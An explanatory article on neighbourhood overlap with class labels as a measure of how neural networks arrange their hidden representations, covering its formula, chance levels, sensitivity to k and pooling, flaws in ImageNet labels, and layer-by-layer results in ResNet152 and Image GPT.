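# Neighbourhood overlap with class labels: what it shows about transformer representations, and what it cannot show

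## What are hidden states, nearest neighbours and class labels?

Neighbourhood overlap with class labels, or class overlap for short, measures how a neural network arranges its inputs internally. A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a word through a long series of steps, and after each step it represents the photograph as a different list of numbers. Class overlap helps show at which step the lists for two photographs of different dogs become closer together than the lists for a dog and a cat in front of the same background. At the start, we would expect the dog and the cat to be closer, because the shared background makes up most of both pictures.

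Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, asked in which layer of an image classifier pictures of cats come together. To answer this, they computed one number for each layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this number as the average fraction of a point's neighbours that share its class. This definition depends on what the points are, what makes one point a neighbour of another, and where the classes come from.

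One photograph can illustrate all three terms. It shows three whippets sitting on a pavement, to the left of a shop sign with the word BARBER.

### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A layer is one step in the series. It takes in numbers, does a calculation on them and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the constants in the calculation. They stay fixed after training, so a given photograph always produces the same numbers at a given layer.

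Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, handle an input as a sequence of tokens, which are small units of the data. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studies protein models with about 20 possible tokens, the amino acids, and an image model whose tokens are 512 colours. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length, and adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers with the same design then updates these vectors one layer at a time. In each layer, an operation called attention can add information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately.

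A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that represents the token at that layer. "Hidden" means only that the vector lies between the model's input and output, where a user does not see it. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can save and study its hidden states.

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, and some also produce images. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these models, which follow two different designs. In LLaVA, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, and an adapter converts those vectors into a form the language model can take. The language model is Qwen2-7B, which others had already trained on text. Emu3, an open model from 2024, uses a single transformer trained from scratch on images and text, with no adapter or ready-made language model. Its encoder replaces each part of the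 image with an entry from a fixed list of visual codes, much as text is broken into entries from a list of word pieces.

In Emu3 the whippet photograph becomes 1,024 image tokens. One might cover part of an ear and some pavement behind it, and the sign will spread over several, but none stands for "a dog". An end-of-image token follows, which has no picture content of its own and marks the passage from image to text. The text comes after it. To have the model name an animal, Serra and colleagues used the words "This animal is a" and let the model continue. The tokens pass through 32 layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The image tokens of one photograph therefore produce 1,024 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 134 million.

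In models of this type, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The hidden states of the image tokens therefore cannot depend on the question, which comes later. The end-of-image token comes after all 1,024 image tokens, so its hidden state can contain information from all of them. The hidden states of the question tokens can depend on the image tokens, the end-of-image token, or both.

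### Distance and nearest neighbours

A hidden state of two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but distance works the same way there. Doimo and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues both use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind. One subtracts the two vectors number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

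d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Suppose the whippet photograph lies at (1, 2), another dog photograph at (2, 2) and a cat photograph at (4, 6). The whippet photograph is then a distance of 1 from the other dog photograph and 5 from the cat photograph.

Before the first layer, the numbers are the colour values of the pixels, and how close two pictures are in those values has little to do with what they show. Doimo and colleagues found that at this stage their photographs fell roughly into a light group and a dark group. If someone took the whippet photograph at night, its neighbours at this stage would mostly be other dark pictures, whatever they showed.

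A distance of 5 may be large at one layer and small at another, because the size of the numbers changes from layer to layer. Ranking the photographs by distance avoids this problem. For each photograph, the researcher computes the distance at one layer to every other photograph in a collection and keeps the k closest, where the researcher chooses k. These are the photograph's k nearest neighbours at that layer. Doimo and colleagues used 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and set k to 30. For the whippet photograph, they would compute 89,999 distances and keep the 30 closest photographs, then repeat this at the next layer, where the list may be different.

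A list of nearest neighbours always has k entries, even for an unusual picture that lies far from everything else. Neighbours need not be mutual, because each of those k pictures may have k others closer to it than the unusual one. The list also depends on the collection. If a picture shows a whippet and the collection contains no other whippets, none can appear in its list.

Finding a photograph's nearest neighbours requires one point per photograph, but a transformer produces more than a thousand per layer. A researcher can pick a single position, such as the end-of-image token, and use the hidden state at that position for every photograph. The alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of many tokens into one vector, usually by averaging. With Emu3's 1,024 image tokens, the first number of the pooled vector would be the mean of the 1,024 hidden states' first numbers, and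 so on for all 4,096 numbers. Valeriani and colleagues averaged in this way, which allowed them to compare protein sequences of different lengths.

Averaging gives every token the same weight, so if the barber's sign takes up 20 of the 1,024 image tokens, those tokens make up about 2% of the average. It also ignores order, so shuffling the vectors doesn't change the mean. Doimo and colleagues studied convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across a picture and doesn't use tokens. In these networks, all the numbers at a layer together form a single vector for the image.

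### What an ImageNet label records

A class label is a name from a fixed list that a dataset attaches to each input. All the studies above that measure class overlap on photographs take their labels from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures from the web, sorted by noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and one label for each photograph. The classes are finer than everyday categories, with 120 dog breeds and no class "dog", so the whippet photograph shares its label with other whippets but not with a husky.

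The makers of ImageNet sent each class name and its synonyms to several search engines, in several languages, and collected the resulting pictures. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at the pictures next to a definition of the class and selected those that contained such an object, regardless of the number of objects or clutter in the scene. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query fixes the label before anyone sees the picture, and that the workers only confirm it, without knowing the other classes. "Barbershop" is also an ImageNet class, so if the whippet photograph had turned up in a search for barbershops, the workers might well have approved it under that name.

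Serra and colleagues describe the ImageNet label as the identity of the main object, which is a fair summary for many photographs but a poor one for a sizeable minority. Tsipras and colleagues had people annotate 10,000 of the images again and found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also argues that a single label can badly under-represent a picture with several equally prominent things in it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the extreme example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" in which objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes are visible.

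In the most thorough recount so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. By their count, 33.3% need more than one label, 3.8% contain nothing from the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The last figure is far higher than the error rate reported by Russakovsky and colleagues, who found 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Part of the gap probably arises because it is much easier to accept a suggested label that looks right than to work out which of 1,000 labels is right. For example, one image labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which a non-expert can hardly tell apart from it. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

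Even a correct label leaves out most of what is in a photograph. The label "whippet" doesn't record that there are three dogs, that they are at the left, or that a sign beside them reads BARBER. A picture of one whippet running across a field has the same label as the example, but a picture of three huskies to the left of the same sign does not. Within-class content is whatever differs between inputs that share a label.

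Other annotations record some of the missing information, but class overlap with ImageNet labels does not use them. Russakovsky and colleagues had workers draw boxes around every instance of the labelled object in the validation and test images and in part of the training set, and the average class has 1.61 instances per image. Those boxes belong to a separate task, in which a program must find the object as well as name it. Volkov and colleagues drew 96,051 boxes on the validation images, including boxes around objects of other classes, and marked objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. Five or more objects of one class can share a single box, which does not record their exact number.

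### Readable, arranged and used

Papers in this field often state that a layer "encodes" some property of the image, such as the number of dogs. This could mean that the number can be read from the hidden states, that the hidden states are arranged according to it, or that the model uses it. These claims need different evidence.

A property is readable if some procedure can recover it from the hidden state. The usual procedure is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states saved from a layer. For example, if a probe gives the right number of dogs in photographs it was not trained on, the number is readable at that layer.

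Hidden states are arranged by a property if photographs that agree in it lie near one another. Class overlap tests for this, with the class label as the property. If nearly all the neighbours of a photograph share its number of dogs, one can read that number off the neighbours, so a strong arrangement makes a property readable. But a property can be readable even when the hidden states are not arranged by it. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, the brightness of the background on a scale from 0 to 100 and the number of dogs. The whippet photograph lies at (40, 3), another picture of three dogs at (70, 3) and a picture of one dog at (41, 1). The second number gives the dog count exactly. Yet the other picture of three dogs is 30 away from the whippet photograph and the picture of one dog only about 2.2, because brightness varies far more than the count and so dominates the distance.

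The model uses a property if its later calculations, and ultimately its answer, depend on it. Neither a probe nor a list of neighbours can establish that. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace the distinction between decoding and use to neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons why an accurate probe proves little about use. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, later layers may not use the property, and a powerful enough probe can exploit noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a token can also influence a model's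 answer even when a probe recovers little from it, and recommends asking separately what information is present and what the model uses.

To test whether a model uses a hidden state, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. In attention knockout, they set chosen attention weights to zero so that, for example, the words of the question can no longer take in information from the end-of-image token. In activation patching, they run the model on two photographs and replace a hidden state from one run with the matching hidden state from the other. If the model would have answered "whippet" but answers "husky" when given the end-of-image state from a husky photograph, that state affects the answer. However, Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable one part of a network, later parts can partly make up for the loss, so a small effect does not show that the model wasn't using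 the disabled part.

The papers' terms do not always distinguish these claims. Valeriani and colleagues call class overlap a "semantic probe", although computing it requires no trained classifier. Serra and colleagues introduce it as a way to evaluate how well hidden states encode an abstract property of the image, then use knockout and patching to test whether the model relies on those hidden states.

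## How is class overlap computed, and how should a value be read?

Doimo and colleagues compute class overlap at one layer from two tables, called adjacency matrices, each with one row and one column for every image in the collection. In the neighbour table, Aˡ, the entry in row i and column j is 1 if image j is one of the k nearest neighbours of image i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. In the label table, Aᵍᵗ, the entry is 1 if images i and j have the same class label, and 0 otherwise. "gt" stands for "ground truth", meaning labels that researchers treat as correct.

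Multiplying the two tables entry by entry leaves a 1 only where image j is a neighbour of image i and also belongs to its class. The sum of row i is then the number of same-class neighbours of image i, and dividing by k turns this number into a share between 0 and 1. Class overlap is the average of these shares over all N images:

χ^(l,gt) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aˡᵢⱼ Aᵍᵗᵢⱼ

An image has the same label as itself, but it is never on its own list of neighbours, so it does not count towards the overlap. For 90,000 photographs, each table has 8.1 billion entries, but only 30 entries in each row of the neighbour table are 1, so a program can store just the lists of neighbours and check their labels.

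The measure comes from data visualisation. Doimo and colleagues note that it is the same as the "neighboring hit", for which they cite *Least square projection* by Paulovich, Nonato and colleagues (2008), which presents a method for placing documents on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) uses the measure to judge such maps, under the name "neighborhood hit", alongside three measures that ignore the labels. Researchers still use it to compare maps of the same data. *MAPLE* (2026), for example, reports 0.922 for its own map of handwritten digits and 0.911 for a map made with UMAP, a popular older method. Doimo and colleagues applied the measure to the layers of a network.

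### An example with six animals

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, so every photograph is a point on a line. Cats A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 5, and dogs D, E and F lie at 4, 6.5 and 8.2. With k = 2, the neighbour lists are as follows.

| Photograph | Position | Two nearest neighbours | Share with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0 | cat B, dog D | 1/2 |
| Cat B | 1 | cat A, dog D | 1/2 |
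| Cat C | 5 | dog D, dog E | 0 |
| Dog D | 4 | cat C, dog E | 1/2 |
| Dog E | 6.5 | cat C, dog F | 1/2 |
| Dog F | 8.2 | dog E, cat C | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 2.5, so the class overlap is 2.5/6, or about 0.42. Cat C lowers the overlap because both of its neighbours are dogs and because it takes up a place on every dog's list of neighbours.

Suppose that the next layer moves cat C from 5 to 1.8 and leaves the others where they were. All three cats then have only cats as neighbours, and dogs E and F have only dogs. Dog D still has cat C as a neighbour, along with dog E. The shares add up to 5.5, and the class overlap rises to about 0.92.

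The same six photographs can show how much the neighbour lists themselves changed between the two layers. Replacing the label table in the formula with the other layer's neighbour table gives the layer-to-layer overlap, which is the average share of neighbours that are the same at both layers. This calculation requires no labels. Cat A, for example, keeps cat B but loses dog D, cat C keeps neither of its neighbours, and dog D keeps both. Across all six photographs, 6 of the 12 neighbours stay the same, so the layer-to-layer overlap is 0.5.

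### The chance level

An overlap of 0.42 sounds like a partial success, but it is hardly better than chance. Each cat has five possible neighbours, two of which are cats, so a list drawn at random would contain cats 2/5 of the time. In general, if all classes are the same size, the chance level is

(class size − 1) / (N − 1)

Doimo and colleagues use 300 classes of 300 photographs, so the overlap expected by chance is 299/89,999, or about 0.0033. For 100 classes of 100 photographs, it is 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, and for two large classes of equal size, it is just under 0.5. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) uses the simpler estimate of 1/K for K classes. This is close enough for large classes but too high for small ones. For example, with three cats and three dogs, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.4.

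An overlap of 0.45 is therefore below chance for two equal classes and more than 130 times the chance level for 300. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's doctoral thesis, shows the effect of coarse labels in ResNet152, a convolutional image classifier, as it learns from ImageNet. About half of ImageNet's photographs show animals and the rest show objects, so random neighbours would share the same one of these two labels about 50% of the time. After one pass through the training photographs, 90% of neighbours at the output already do.

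Unequal class sizes raise the chance level. With 900 cats and 100 dogs, it is about 0.82, because most photographs show cats and most of their possible neighbours do too. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which studies models that predict the forces between atoms, computes the chance level from the class frequencies and corrects the overlap for it. A simple correction is to subtract the chance level and divide by 1 minus the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the cat and dog example, an overlap of 0.90 becomes about 0.44.

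Layer-to-layer overlap has a much lower chance level, because an image has only k neighbours at the other layer to match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives this level by treating the two neighbour lists as unrelated. Each of the k neighbours at one layer then has a k/(N − 1) chance of being among the k neighbours at the other, so the expected overlap is k/(N − 1). For 90,000 photographs and k = 30, that is about 0.0003.

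### Why 0.35 can go with high accuracy

Valeriani and colleagues report a class overlap of 0.35 at the best layer of the largest version of Image GPT, a transformer trained to predict images pixel by pixel, without labels. They used 300 classes and k = 30, so on average 10.5 of a photograph's 30 neighbours share its label, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. The 0.35 is an average fraction of neighbours, so it doesn't mean that a classifier using these representations would be right about a third of the time.

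The same class overlap can occur with very different accuracies for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a photograph the most common label among its neighbours. If a whippet photograph has 30 neighbours, 10 of them whippets and the other 20 from 20 different classes, the classifier correctly chooses whippet. If every photograph had a list like this, the overlap would be 0.33 and the classifier would always be right. If instead a third of the photographs had only same-class neighbours and the rest had none, the overlap would be the same but the accuracy would be a third. The accuracy could even be zero, if a wrong label were the most common in every list. For example, a whippet photograph with 10 whippets and 15 Italian greyhounds among its 30 neighbours still has a same-class share of 0.33, but the classifier labels it Italian greyhound, a breed that looks very similar.

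If more than half of a point's k nearest neighbours share its class, a vote among them will classify it correctly. With a smaller share, the vote may still be correct, depending on how the remaining neighbours are divided among the other classes, which class overlap does not record. With k = 1, only one neighbour votes, so class overlap equals the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier. *MAPLE* lists class overlap and nearest-neighbour accuracy as separate measures.

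The thesis also allows a comparison between class overlap and a network's classification accuracy. At the end of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the overlap is 0.37, and the network classifies 56.5% of photographs correctly. VGG19, a deeper convolutional network, has an overlap of 0.80 and an accuracy of 74.2%. The Vision Transformer that Doimo studied has a lower overlap than VGG19, 0.75, but a higher accuracy, 85%. The network with the higher overlap therefore need not be the better classifier. The comparison is rough, because the overlaps come from training photographs in 300 classes and the accuracies from the standard test with 1,000 classes.

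A single average can also hide large differences between photographs. At layer 151 of ResNet152, the average overlap is about 0.7, or 21 same-class neighbours out of 30. Doimo and colleagues plotted the share of same-class neighbours for each photograph and found two groups, one with shares near 1 and another with shares near 0. At layer 142, where the average is 0.10, most photographs have almost no same-class neighbours, but a small group already has many. The program already calculates each share to get the average, so a histogram needs no extra computation.

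### Choices that change the value

The class overlap of the six animals depends on k. It is 0.5 with k = 1 and 0.42 with k = 2. With k = 5, each animal's list contains all the others, so the overlap is 0.4, the chance level, wherever the points lie.

Class size limits how high the overlap can be. A photograph in a class of 300 has 299 possible matches, so with k = 30 all of its neighbours could share its class. Valeriani and colleagues also grouped proteins into 288 superfamilies, some with only ten members. A protein in a superfamily of ten has nine possible matches, so with k = 50 its share cannot exceed 0.18, even if all nine are among its neighbours. They used k = 10 for their main analysis, and they attribute the lower values they found at k = 50 to superfamilies with fewer than 50 members.

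Both groups checked whether their findings depend on k. Doimo and colleagues found that the curve of class overlap across the layers keeps its shape over a wide range of k, although the rise near the end of the network is hard to see at k = 300. Valeriani and colleagues found the same shape for k between 1 and 50, in a protein model and in Image GPT. These checks support claims about where in a network the overlap rises or falls, but they do not justify comparing a value at k = 10 with one at k = 30. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* averages over every k from 1 to 100, and also looks at small, medium and large neighbourhoods separately.

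Increasing the number of images, N, can raise or lower the overlap, depending on which images are added. For a whippet photograph, adding more whippets makes neighbours of the same class more likely, while adding other dog breeds makes them less likely. Doimo and colleagues varied N while keeping the ratio of classes to images per class constant, and the curves again kept their shape. The design of *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) would separate the two effects more cleanly. It measures how many neighbours two models have in common for about 1,000 fixed images, and enlarges only the pool that the neighbours are drawn from. It also compares a fixed k with a k that grows in proportion to the pool.

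The distance measure is another choice. Euclidean distance depends on the direction and length of the vectors, while cosine distance depends only on direction. The point (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than to (3, 3) in Euclidean distance, but closer to (3, 3) in cosine distance because (3, 3) lies in the same direction. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, avoid this disagreement by first scaling every vector to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures rank neighbours in the same order.

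A few very large coordinates can dominate the distance, as brightness outweighed the number of dogs in the earlier example. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a difference of 20 in one number adds about ten times as much to the squared distance as differences of 0.1 in all the others combined. If that one number is unrelated to the class, the overlap may be low even though the others follow the class closely. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* tests for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling its main directions so that the data varies equally along each, and recomputing the overlap. A large increase would suggest that a few directions had been hiding the grouping by class. No increase is harder to interpret, because whitening also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise. Rotating all the vectors together or multiplying them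 all by the same number leaves the neighbours unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others can change them.

For transformers, the first step is choosing how to pool the token vectors. In the smallest Image GPT, a photograph has 524,288 numbers at each layer, and Valeriani and colleagues judged that their computers could not calculate distances between 90,000 such vectors. Averaging over the tokens leaves 512 numbers. They checked the effect of averaging in a convolutional network by measuring intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Averaging lowered the intrinsic dimension curve but preserved its shape. This is only indirect evidence about class overlap, which depends on which images are a photograph's neighbours.

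Rizwan and colleagues give more direct evidence from language models that pooling affects which inputs are close. They compared the average hidden state of all tokens in a sentence with the hidden state of the last token, and tested which places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The average generally did better, by a clear margin on one dataset and a smaller one on another. A low overlap at the last token therefore does not mean the average would also have a low overlap, even at the same layer of the same model.

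Some photographs appear on far more neighbour lists than others. With k = 30, each of the 90,000 photographs appears on 30 lists on average, but at layer 34 of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found one that appeared on 75,663 lists, or 84% of them. Such points are called hubs. They arise here because the photographs' representations lie roughly on a sphere in a space of many dimensions, with a few near the centre. Two random points on such a sphere are usually about 1.4 times the radius apart, but each is only one radius from the centre, so a point near the centre is usually closer to the others than they are to each other.

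The hubs at this layer are mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. Only 299 other photographs share the most common hub's label, so it is a neighbour with the wrong label on at least 75,364 lists. A few dozen such hubs could fill most of every list and keep class overlap near zero, even if the remaining photographs lay close to others of their class. Hubs can also raise layer-to-layer overlap, because an image that is a hub at both layers is a shared neighbour for most photographs. Counting how many lists each image appears on identifies the hubs.

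### High overlap without abstraction

A high class overlap shows that images with the same label lie close together. It does not show that the network has learned what they have in common, because they may have been similar from the start. For example, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes, Doimo and colleagues measured an overlap of about 0.78 on the raw pixels, against a chance level of about 0.1. Two handwritten 1s have ink in many of the same places, so their pixel distance is small. The overlap reaches 1 by layer 34, but the raw pixels already account for most of the difference between chance and 1.

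Doimo and colleagues also shrank the digits and moved each one to a random position in a larger picture. Two ones may then have no ink in the same place, so pixel distance is a much poorer guide to the digit. In this version, the overlap rose through the layers, more like the curve for photographs. The labels and the handwriting were the same in both versions, so the early high values for ordinary MNIST came largely from how its makers had centred and scaled the digits.

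For ImageNet photographs, the overlap on raw pixels is close to zero, which rules out this simple explanation but leaves others. If most husky photographs show snow and most whippet photographs show grass, a layer that responded only to ground texture would still place photographs of the same breed near each other. Pixel distance would not reveal this problem, because it compares pictures position by position, and snow can lie anywhere in a picture. A better test is to add photographs of huskies on grass and whippets in snow, and see whether their neighbours share their breed or their background.

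Rizwan and colleagues ran a similar test on text, using groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that repeats many of the original's words but changes the meaning. For example, the original could be "a black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase "a white cat flees from a black dog", and the distractor "a white dog chases a black cat". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Shared words caused failures throughout the models they tested, though fewer in the later layers. Even models trained to judge whether texts have similar meanings had trouble when the distractor changed only a colour or who did what to whom. So if texts with the same label tend to use the same words, class overlap may be high just because of the shared vocabulary.

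Valeriani and colleagues used superfamilies as the class labels for proteins. Members of a superfamily have a common ancestor and a similar structure, but their amino acid sequences may be very different. Each superfamily contains several families of more closely related proteins. To reduce the effect of surface similarity, they excluded neighbours from the same family when computing the overlap, so a protein could not score well just by being near its closest relatives. A comparable step for photographs would be to exclude neighbours from the same photographer or the same burst of shots, but ImageNet labels do not include this information.

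### Baselines to report with a value

The natural baseline for an overlap value is the overlap at the input layer, computed with the same images, labels and k. Without that baseline, a rise from 0.78 to 1 would look more impressive than a rise from near zero to 0.7, although the second is a much larger change. In a transformer, the closest equivalent to the input layer is the set of vectors that enter the first layer, pooled in the same way as the later hidden states.

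A second comparison is with an untrained network that has the same design but random constants. Its layers still filter, combine and shrink the picture, which can bring similar photographs together without any training. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* uses an untrained ResNet152 as a baseline for a different analysis, which looks for dense groups of photographs. In the untrained network, more than 85% of the photographs fell into groups of over 1,000, much larger than a class, which has 300. Computing class overlap in an untrained network would show how much of a trained network's value comes from training and how much from the design.

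Randomly shuffling the labels among the images and recomputing the overlap many times shows how far it can differ from the chance level by luck. The six animals can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so we can check them all. The overlap averages exactly 0.4 over the ten divisions and is 0.42 or higher in six of them, so the original value of 0.42 is no evidence that the positions follow the labels. The results vary far less with 90,000 photographs, but the check remains useful for small datasets.

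Comparing with chance matters more when researchers report only the best of many layers, since the highest of 32 values will tend to lie above chance even if none of the layers follows the labels. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this when comparing two models. It shuffles which input in one model goes with which in the other, uses the same shuffle at every layer, and keeps the highest score. After 500 shuffles, a real score has to exceed 95% of these highest scores to count as significant. For class overlap, one would shuffle the labels in the same way. But shuffling cannot show whether the overlap comes from the huskies or the snow behind them, because it separates the labels from both.

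## Where in a network do classes form?

Computing class overlap at every layer shows where inputs with the same label become neighbours. In convolutional image classifiers, overlap stays near zero for most of the network and rises just before the output. In transformers that learn from images or proteins without labels, it is highest in the middle layers. In language models, where same-label inputs become neighbours depends on which labels the researcher picks.

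### The last layers of ResNet152

In 2020, Doimo and colleagues measured the overlap with class labels across the layers of a ResNet152 trained to classify ImageNet images. The overlap was still only 0.10 at layer 142 but reached 0.72 by layer 151. Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, adds values of about 0.2 at layer 145 and 0.5 at layer 148, and 0.83 at the output.

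After the first layer, the neighbour lists also change most near the end. The first layer replaces about 80% of each photograph's neighbours. From then until layer 142, each layer keeps about 95% of them, and it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half the list. Layer 142 alone replaces 45%. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which small crystals appear in a liquid and then grow quickly. The crystals correspond to the few photographs that already have many same-class neighbours at layer 142.

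The thesis found that overlap rose late in ten convolutional networks from four families, and the rise tended to come later and more abruptly in deeper networks. It was less abrupt on easier data. For example, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the overlap in ResNet152 started to grow at layer 34 and climbed gradually.

The Vision Transformer was also trained to classify ImageNet images, but its overlap curve is much smoother than ResNet152's. The thesis reports an overlap of about 0.4 by the twelfth of the model's 24 blocks, 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and 0.75 at the end. Classification training can therefore explain why the curve ends high, but not why it rises so suddenly in ResNet152. Part of the difference may come from how one counts depth, because each Vision Transformer block contains an attention step and two further layers.

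### Two large groups before the classes

The earlier layers can still organise the photographs when class overlap is near zero. Doimo and colleagues also searched each layer for dense groups, without using labels. They estimated how crowded the space is around each photograph from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour. A photograph in a more crowded spot than all its neighbours is the peak of a group, and every other photograph joins the group of its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. They merged two groups if the dip in density between their peaks was small enough to be sampling noise.

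The light and dark groups at the input had disappeared by layer 34, which had a single peak. At layer 97 there were two large groups, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of things people have made. At layer 142 these two groups still contained 97% of the photographs.

Doimo and colleagues compared the groups with labels using the adjusted Rand index. For every pair of photographs, it checks whether being in the same group corresponds to having the same label. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. For the labels "animal" and "artefact", the index reached 0.22. If both groups and both labels were equally large, this would mean that about 73% of the photographs were in the right group, so the groups matched the labels better than chance, but only roughly.

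A layer could separate animals from artefacts perfectly and still barely raise the overlap with the 300 ImageNet class labels. If a layer separates 150 animal classes from 150 artefact classes but mixes the classes at random within each half, the neighbours of a whippet photograph are a random sample of the other 44,999 animal photographs, 299 of which show whippets. The expected overlap is then 0.0066 instead of the chance level of 0.0033, a difference too small to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The same neighbours would give an overlap of 1 if the labels were "animal" and "artefact".

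After layer 142, the two large groups broke up, with the most similar classes staying together longest. At layer 145 there were groups of spiders, of four-wheeled vehicles, and of Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows, three thick-coated dog breeds. At layer 148 some groups contained a single class, such as piggy banks. The index for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55, while the index for animals and artefacts fell to 0. The network still distinguished animals from artefacts, but the index is lower when photographs with the same label are in different groups, and the animals were now in many groups.

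Class overlap does not have this problem. Every neighbour of the same breed is also an animal, so at any layer the overlap with coarse labels is at least as high as the overlap with the fine labels they contain. The two curves can still rise at different depths. Linear probes in the thesis showed a similar order. In ResNet152, probe accuracy stopped improving around layer 124 for telling animals from objects, but improved until layer 151 for the 300 classes. In the Vision Transformer, the corresponding blocks were 11 and 18.

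The coarse division also comes first during training. It was largely in place at the output of ResNet152 after one pass through the training photographs, while the overlap with the 300 classes grew mostly over the first 13 of 90 passes.

### Why linear CKA shows a smoother change

Earlier comparisons of layers had found more gradual change. One of the methods they used was linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA. For each layer, one subtracts the average hidden state from every hidden state and fills a table K with the dot products of all pairs. A dot product is large and positive when two vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Linear CKA measures how similar the tables of two layers l and m are:

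CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kˡᵢⱼ Kᵐᵢⱼ / √[Σᵢⱼ (Kˡᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (Kᵐᵢⱼ)²]

The result is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from scale. Every pair of photographs affects the result, however far apart they are, and the pairs with the largest dot products affect it most. Large divisions, such as that between animals and artefacts, therefore dominate the result, whereas neighbourhood overlap depends only on which photographs are closest.

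For example, suppose the output layer places four equally large classes at the corners of a rectangle: whippets at (−2, −1), huskies at (−2, 1), barbershops at (2, −1) and minivans at (2, 1). An earlier layer has only the first coordinate, so whippets and huskies both lie at −2, and barbershops and minivans both lie at 2. Linear CKA between the two layers is 4/√17, or about 0.97, which suggests that the representation changes very little after the earlier layer. But with a little random scatter around each position, only about half of a whippet photograph's neighbours at the earlier layer show whippets, while all of them do at the output.

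Doimo and colleagues compared the measures on 5,000 photographs. Linear CKA with the output layer rose steadily from the early layers on, while the share of neighbours in common with the output stayed low until near the end. They then replaced the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off with distance. When the kernel was so narrow that only very close pairs counted, the CKA curve looked much like the overlap curve, and wider kernels made it smoother. So the broad arrangement of the photographs changes gradually, while their nearest neighbours change late and suddenly. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because most earlier studies used simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

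### Transformers trained without labels

Valeriani and colleagues extended the method to transformers in 2023. They measured class overlap in three versions of Image GPT, using as many photographs and classes as the ResNet152 study. In all three, overlap peaked about 40% of the way through the network.

| Version of Image GPT | Parameters | Blocks | Picture size in pixels | Highest class overlap |
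|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 76 million | 24 | 32 × 32 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 455 million | 36 | 48 × 48 | 0.27 |
| Large | 1.4 billion | 48 | 64 × 64 | 0.35 |

The overlap increases with model size, but the larger versions also receive higher-resolution images, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Low resolution alone could reduce the overlap, since it is hard for anyone to tell a whippet from an Italian greyhound at 32 × 32 pixels.

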